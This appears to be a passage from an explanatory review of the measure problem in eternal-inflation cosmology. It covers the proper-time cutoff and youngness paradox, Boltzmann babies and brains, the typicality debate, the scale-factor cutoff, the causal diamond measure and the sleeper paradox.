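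Because the measure gives more weight to regions that inflated longer, it may face a problem called the Q catastrophe, where Q is the size of the density variations from which galaxies grow. If inflation stretches a region by ten more factors of e in length, the region's weight increases by a factor of exp(30), or about ten trillion. A region where life is ten trillion times rarer per unit of volume can therefore hold as many observers as ours. In some models, longer inflation produces smaller density variations, so the measure could predict a much smoother universe than the one we see. Linde and colleagues did not know whether this was a real problem, and Linde and Noorbala mention several proposed solutions.

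Linde still defends the correction, repeating in his 2014 review, *Inflationary Cosmology after Planck 2013*, that the properly modified measure has no youngness problem, though he does not claim to know which measure is best. Nobody in this exchange defends the uncorrected cutoff. According to *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013*, however, the critics of inflation Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb relied on it to argue that inflation is unlikely to have produced our universe, even though they recognised that it fails.

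In *Self-Organised Localisation*, Giudice, McCullough and You (2021) apply proper-time weighting more carefully to a problem in particle physics. They try to explain why several constants of nature, including the mass of the Higgs boson, seem to lie close to a boundary between two phases. They suppose that such a constant depends on a field φ, which fluctuates during inflation. Regions where φ has more energy expand faster, so they gain volume when proper time is used as the clock. Under suitable conditions, φ ends up extremely close to the value at which the phase changes in most of the volume.

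Giudice and colleagues accept that the plain cutoff conflicts with observation, but they argue that this does not affect φ. The energy of φ varies so gently that its value is practically the same in a region that has just finished inflating as in one 13.7 billion years old. The bias towards young regions therefore leaves the distribution of φ unchanged. The bias does affect the field that drives inflation, so they need a separate remedy for that field. They show that the stationary measure would work, because restarting the clock for the inflating field only rescales the distribution of φ.

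This lets their mechanism avoid the youngness paradox, but it still depends on the choice of clock. Giudice and colleagues describe the possible clocks by a number ξ, which is 1 for proper time and 0 for the amount of expansion. For values in between, φ still concentrates near the boundary unless ξ is extremely close to 0. But many cosmologists adopted the scale-factor cutoff, which uses ξ = 0, after the proper-time cutoff failed.

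## Typicality as a test, and how other measures fare

The case against the proper-time cutoff assumes that a good theory should not make us extremely unusual. Hartle and Srednicki (2007) reject that assumption in *Are We Typical?*. They imagine two theories. In theory A, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber us because Jupiter is so much larger than Earth. In theory B, nobody lives on Jupiter. Humans are typical only if theory B is true, but it would be absurd to conclude from this, without looking, that Jupiter is uninhabited.

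### The selection fallacy

Hartle and Srednicki trace the mistake, which they call the selection fallacy, to a single factor. If there are H humans and J Jovians, someone who assumes typicality multiplies the probability of our data by H/(H + J), the chance that a randomly picked intelligent being is human. This would be correct if somebody had picked a being at random and told us the result, but nobody has. They add that they are both human, and that squaring the factor for that reason would clearly be wrong.

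In their view, our data tell us only that at least one place in the universe contains observers with exactly these data. They illustrate this with a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue, which could stand for two temperatures of the background radiation. If p is the chance that observers exist in a given cycle and N_red is the number of red cycles, the probability that somebody sees red is

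1 − (1 − p)^N_red.

When N_red is large, this is close to 1 even if blue cycles vastly outnumber red ones. So we can't tell from seeing red whether all the cycles are red or only a few. By the same logic, a multiverse full of Boltzmann babies is acceptable as long as it also contains us. Hartle and Srednicki allow a preference for theories that make us typical, but only as an openly stated prior, a judgement made about the theories before looking at the data.

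### What this would do to experiments

Bousso and colleagues reply that this rule would put an end to experimental science. They consider two theories about the spin of an electron. One gives "up" a tiny probability ε, and the other gives "down" the same tiny probability. If we measure "up", we would normally reject the first theory. But if L laboratories across the universe do this experiment, the chance that at least one of them gets "up" under the first theory is

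1 − (1 − ε)^L.

With ε at one in a million and ten million laboratories, the probability that at least one laboratory sees "up" is 99.995%, so our result would be no evidence against the theory. Repeating the measurement helps only if we know L, the number of laboratories. Three "ups" in a row have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ in any one laboratory, which is strong evidence against the theory if there are ten million laboratories but not if there are 10³⁰. In an endlessly inflating universe L is infinite, and no number of repetitions would be enough. Bousso and colleagues also note that building a second laboratory would make the results of both less conclusive.

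They defend typicality on empirical grounds. Scientists have always interpreted experiments as if their own laboratory were typical, and this has worked. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, gives a reason why it should. He requires every theory to assign probabilities that add up to 1 over all the observations somebody could make. Suppose a theory predicts one region where observers see D₁ and 999 regions where they see D₂. Both observations certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to 2. But each observer sees only one of them, so Page assigns a probability of 0.001 to seeing D₁ and 0.999 to seeing D₂.

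Page agrees that nothing physically selected us. He compares this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome of a measurement happens but physicists still calculate as if one had been selected. He also agrees that a theory that makes us atypical can still be plausible if its prior probability is high enough. This is little help to the proper-time cutoff, because a sky at 2.7 K is less likely than the predicted peak by a factor of about exp(3 × 10⁸), and nobody has a reason to favour the cutoff that strongly in advance.

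### Typical of whom?

The Jovian example still shows that typicality can mislead if we apply it to the wrong group. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, propose that the ideal group consists of all observers who have exactly the same information. When these observers do an experiment, the group splits according to what they learn. This definition excludes the Jovians, who know they live on Jupiter, and typicality then matters only for results we don't yet know.

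Restricting the group in this way does not save the proper-time cutoff. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) considers an observer who shares all her memories with a far larger number of Boltzmann brains. For all she knows, she could be any of them, so she should expect her next observation to make no sense. The same reasoning applies to Boltzmann babies. A small fraction of them form with our exact memories, including the memory of a 2.7 K sky, and because they form earlier than we do, the proper-time cutoff makes them far more numerous than we are. We should therefore expect to find ourselves in the hot early universe a moment from now, but our observations repeatedly contradict this prediction.

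Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, later accepted part of this. If our data occur in many places, a theory of the whole universe cannot predict what we will see next, because it does not specify which copy is us. They add a separate assumption, the xerographic distribution, which gives the probability ξ_A that we are copy A. Typicality means setting ξ_A to 1/N for all N copies. Observations then test the theory and the distribution together. They also accept that every laboratory experiment implicitly assumes some kind of typicality.

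For Boltzmann brains, though, they recommend assuming that we are atypical. They give weight only to copies close enough to a big bang that we are probably ordinary observers. The theory makes firm predictions only with this weighting, and each successful prediction supports the assumption.

This remedy fails for babies, which form even closer to the big bang than we did. One would have to exclude the earliest copies as well as the late ones, and even then ordinary observers in slightly younger universes would outnumber us. The laboratory bias would also remain, and Srednicki and Hartle assume typicality for laboratories. A distribution tailored to cancel the youth bias at every age would amount to a new measure. Srednicki and Hartle even suggest that any freedom in choosing the measure should go into the xerographic distribution. On their account, observation still rules out the combination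 of the proper-time cutoff and typicality, and the disagreement is over which of the two to replace.

Later work has not settled whether typicality deserves special status. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) extends the red-and-blue model and finds that assuming typicality makes our data more likely when the theory is fixed, but not always when the theory can vary too. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) treats the better-motivated typicality assumptions as necessary starting points for inquiry that are justified by their usefulness but could turn out to be false.

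### The argument from universal induction

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), a paper mainly about machine learning, argues that the number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a cosmological model. The argument starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that past data give no information about the future unless we favour some possibilities from the outset. Someone who considers every sequence of observations equally likely has no reason to expect the order they have seen so far to continue, so they are in the same position as a Boltzmann brain even if the universe contains none.

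Knowing the laws of physics would not help. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an observer who can even choose those laws, as long as total entropy never decreases, and who has one gigabyte of memory in a known state. If this observer considers every state of the rest of the universe equally likely, their beliefs can never differ from a description of complete disorder by more than one gigabyte of information, which is far too little to establish that stars and galaxies exist.

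Their solution is to favour observations that a short computer program could generate. An orderly past followed by an orderly future takes a shorter program than an orderly past followed by sudden disorder. Observers who reason this way expect order even if they know that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber them.

Ebtekar and colleagues do not discuss babies or cutoffs, and their argument only partly applies to them. It would let us disregard babies that share our memories, just as it lets us disregard Boltzmann brains. But the proper-time cutoff also falsely predicts that ordinary observers should see a warmer sky and neutrons that decay almost at once. A short program could generate those observations too, so a preference for order doesn't correct the predictions. Anyone who used the cutoff to predict when a neutron will decay would do worse than someone who ignored it.

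### The scale-factor cutoff

The scale-factor cutoff follows the same procedure as the proper-time cutoff but with a different clock. Along each path, the clock reads

t = ln a,

where a is the factor by which lengths have grown since the starting patch. De Simone and colleagues picture a dust of test particles spread evenly over the patch. As space expands the dust thins out, and the count stops wherever its density falls below a chosen level.

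On this clock, all expanding space grows by a factor of e in length and e³ in volume whenever t increases by 1, so fast-inflating space loses its advantage. Some of the volume keeps decaying into kinds of vacuum that never inflate again, so the volume still inflating grows slightly more slowly, as exp[(3 − q)t]. De Simone and colleagues show that q is no larger than the decay rate of the slowest-decaying vacuum, which is normally tiny.

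The number of bubbles n(t) grows at this rate too. Now let a be the growth of lengths since a particular bubble formed. Someone who lives at that stage gets into the count only if the bubble formed before t − ln a, so their weight is

n(t − ln a)/n(t) = exp[−(3 − q) ln a] ≈ a⁻³.

Between the ages of 13 and 13.7 billion years, lengths in our universe grew by about 5%. Observers at the later age therefore lose about 15% of their weight, whereas the proper-time cutoff reduces their weight by a factor of exp(10⁶⁰). The laboratory bias also nearly disappears, because at today's expansion rate a result that arrives fifteen minutes later loses about six parts in 10¹⁵ of its weight.

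Boltzmann babies no longer dominate either. When the background radiation was at 300 K, cosmic distances were about 110 times smaller than they are now, so a baby formed then gets roughly a million times our statistical weight. That factor is far too small to compensate for the probability of a 100 kg fluctuation, which is only exp(−10⁴⁰).

Late Boltzmann brains are a more serious threat. In the cold era the volume of a region grows as a³, and so does the rate at which brains form in it. The discount of a⁻³ almost exactly cancels this growth, so each further expansion by a factor of e adds about the same number of brains to the count. Only the decay of the vacuum stops them from accumulating. Let Γ be the number of brains that form, and κ the number of decays, per horizon-sized volume in the time that lengths grow by a factor of e. Adding up all the brains gives a total proportional to

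Γ/(κ − q).

This is finite if κ is greater than q. For the total to be small, every kind of vacuum that can produce brains must, roughly speaking, decay faster than it produces them.

For our vacuum, this condition is mild. De Simone and colleagues put its temperature in the cold era at 2.3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, which makes the chance of a 100 kg fluctuation about exp(−3 × 10⁷¹). This is smaller than the rough figure of exp(−10⁷⁰) from Linde and colleagues. Our vacuum can therefore last up to about exp(3 × 10⁷¹) years and still meet the condition. Page had earlier concluded that it should decay within about 20 billion years, because without the discount the decay has to outpace the growth of space. But the condition could still fail for another vacuum that is unusually stable or produces brains unusually often. De Simone and colleagues conclude only that brains can be rare compared with ordinary observers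 if certain assumptions about the possible vacua hold.

The clock also needs a more precise definition. Space inside a galaxy doesn't expand, so the clock almost stops there, and the cutoff would include nearly the whole future of any galaxy that forms before it. Averaging the expansion over larger regions avoids this, but there are several ways to average, and De Simone and colleagues find none more plausible than the others. The choice hardly affects the comparison between ordinary observers and brains, though it can affect other predictions.

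### The causal diamond measure

In 2006 Bousso proposed a more radical change, the causal diamond measure, which follows a single path through spacetime and counts only what lies in the path's causal diamond. This is the region that a signal from the path's start can reach and from which a signal can reach the path's end. The measure then averages over the path's possible histories, weighting each by its probability.

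A single path passes through one bubble after another, so no growing population of bubbles creates a youth bias. Observers who take 13.7 billion years to appear are therefore not suppressed by anything like exp(−3H_big τ), and Boltzmann babies gain no advantage from forming early that could offset their rarity. Boltzmann brains can still accumulate in the cold era. But accelerating expansion keeps the diamond at a roughly constant size, so brains form in it at a steady rate, and they again stay rare if the vacuum decays before one is likely to have formed.

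In the Boltzmann baby paper, Bousso and colleagues reported that this measure was well defined wherever spacetime can be treated classically, and that its prediction for the cosmological constant matched the data significantly better than any other proposal's. They still wanted to test it by letting more constants of nature vary. The main objection is that, unlike with the proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs, its predictions depend on the starting conditions, because a single path may end before it has visited most kinds of vacuum. De Simone and colleagues find this dependence unattractive.

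### Sleepers and the end of time

Even the scale-factor cutoff gives slightly more weight to events that happen early. Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin turned this into a paradox. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin for each of many people throughout the multiverse, who then sleep for a short time if it lands heads and a long time if it lands tails. When they wake, before they look at a clock, what probability should they give to having slept for a short time?

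Suppose that the number of people who have ever gone to sleep doubles in the extra time that long sleepers spend in bed. The latest bedtime that lets a long sleeper wake before the cutoff is then one doubling earlier than the latest for a short sleeper, when only half as many people have gone to sleep. Short sleepers therefore make up two thirds of those who wake before the cutoff, rather than the obvious answer of one half, however late the cutoff comes. To have this effect, the long sleep must last about three billion years longer than the short one with the scale-factor cutoff and today's expansion rate, but only about 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds longer with the proper-time cutoff and a Planck-scale H_big.

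In 2010, Bousso and Freivogel, with Stefan Leichenauer and Vladimir Rosenhaus, argued from such cases that we must take the cutoff literally as the end of time, and that running into it is a "novel type of catastrophe". If the short sleep is brief enough to ignore, a quarter of all the people who go to bed reach the cutoff before they wake. Moving the cutoff outward does not reduce this fraction, because new sleepers always outnumber old ones. The odds make sense if time ends at the cutoff. People who wake can infer that they probably had the short sleep, since many of the long sleepers never woke.

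Guth and Vanchurin disagree in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*. They point out that mathematicians define the whole numbers by a rule that gives every number a successor, and nobody thinks the numbers end because a computer listing them would run out of memory. Similarly, they argue, the laws of physics can define an infinite multiverse without a cutoff. The cutoff is only used to calculate probabilities, and it disappears when the limit is taken. The drawback is what they call time-delay bias, which favours whichever outcome people learn of sooner, just as the proper-time cutoff favours particles that decay early.

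This shows that a cutoff can be consistent without an end of time, but it does not show that the bias is real. Guth and Vanchurin do not claim that such measures are correct. *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) presents the paradox as an argument against every measure that relies on a geometric cutoff. The causal diamond is one such measure. Expansion carries long sleepers out of the diamond before they wake, so most people who wake inside it have slept for a short time.

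The scale-factor cutoff and the causal diamond have the same kind of bias, but it matters only over billions of years, longer than any experiment, so it does not refute them by itself. The proper-time cutoff fails because its bias matters even for delays far too short to measure.

### No accepted measure

In 2011 Guth and Vanchurin wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had the right answer to the measure problem. In June 2026 Janssen still called it unsolved. He finds it plausible that we are not fluctuations, because we observe a long chain of causes and effects, but concedes that this is ultimately an assumption.

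Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, also describes the Boltzmann-brain paradox as largely open, and stresses that it arises even in a single universe that expands forever. He tries to remove it by treating the universe as static in size, with particle masses that grow over time. The chance of a fluctuation falls exponentially with its mass, so Boltzmann brains become too rare to matter. But Shimon holds that no measurement could distinguish this description from the usual one, so it is hard to see how the two could give different numbers of brains.
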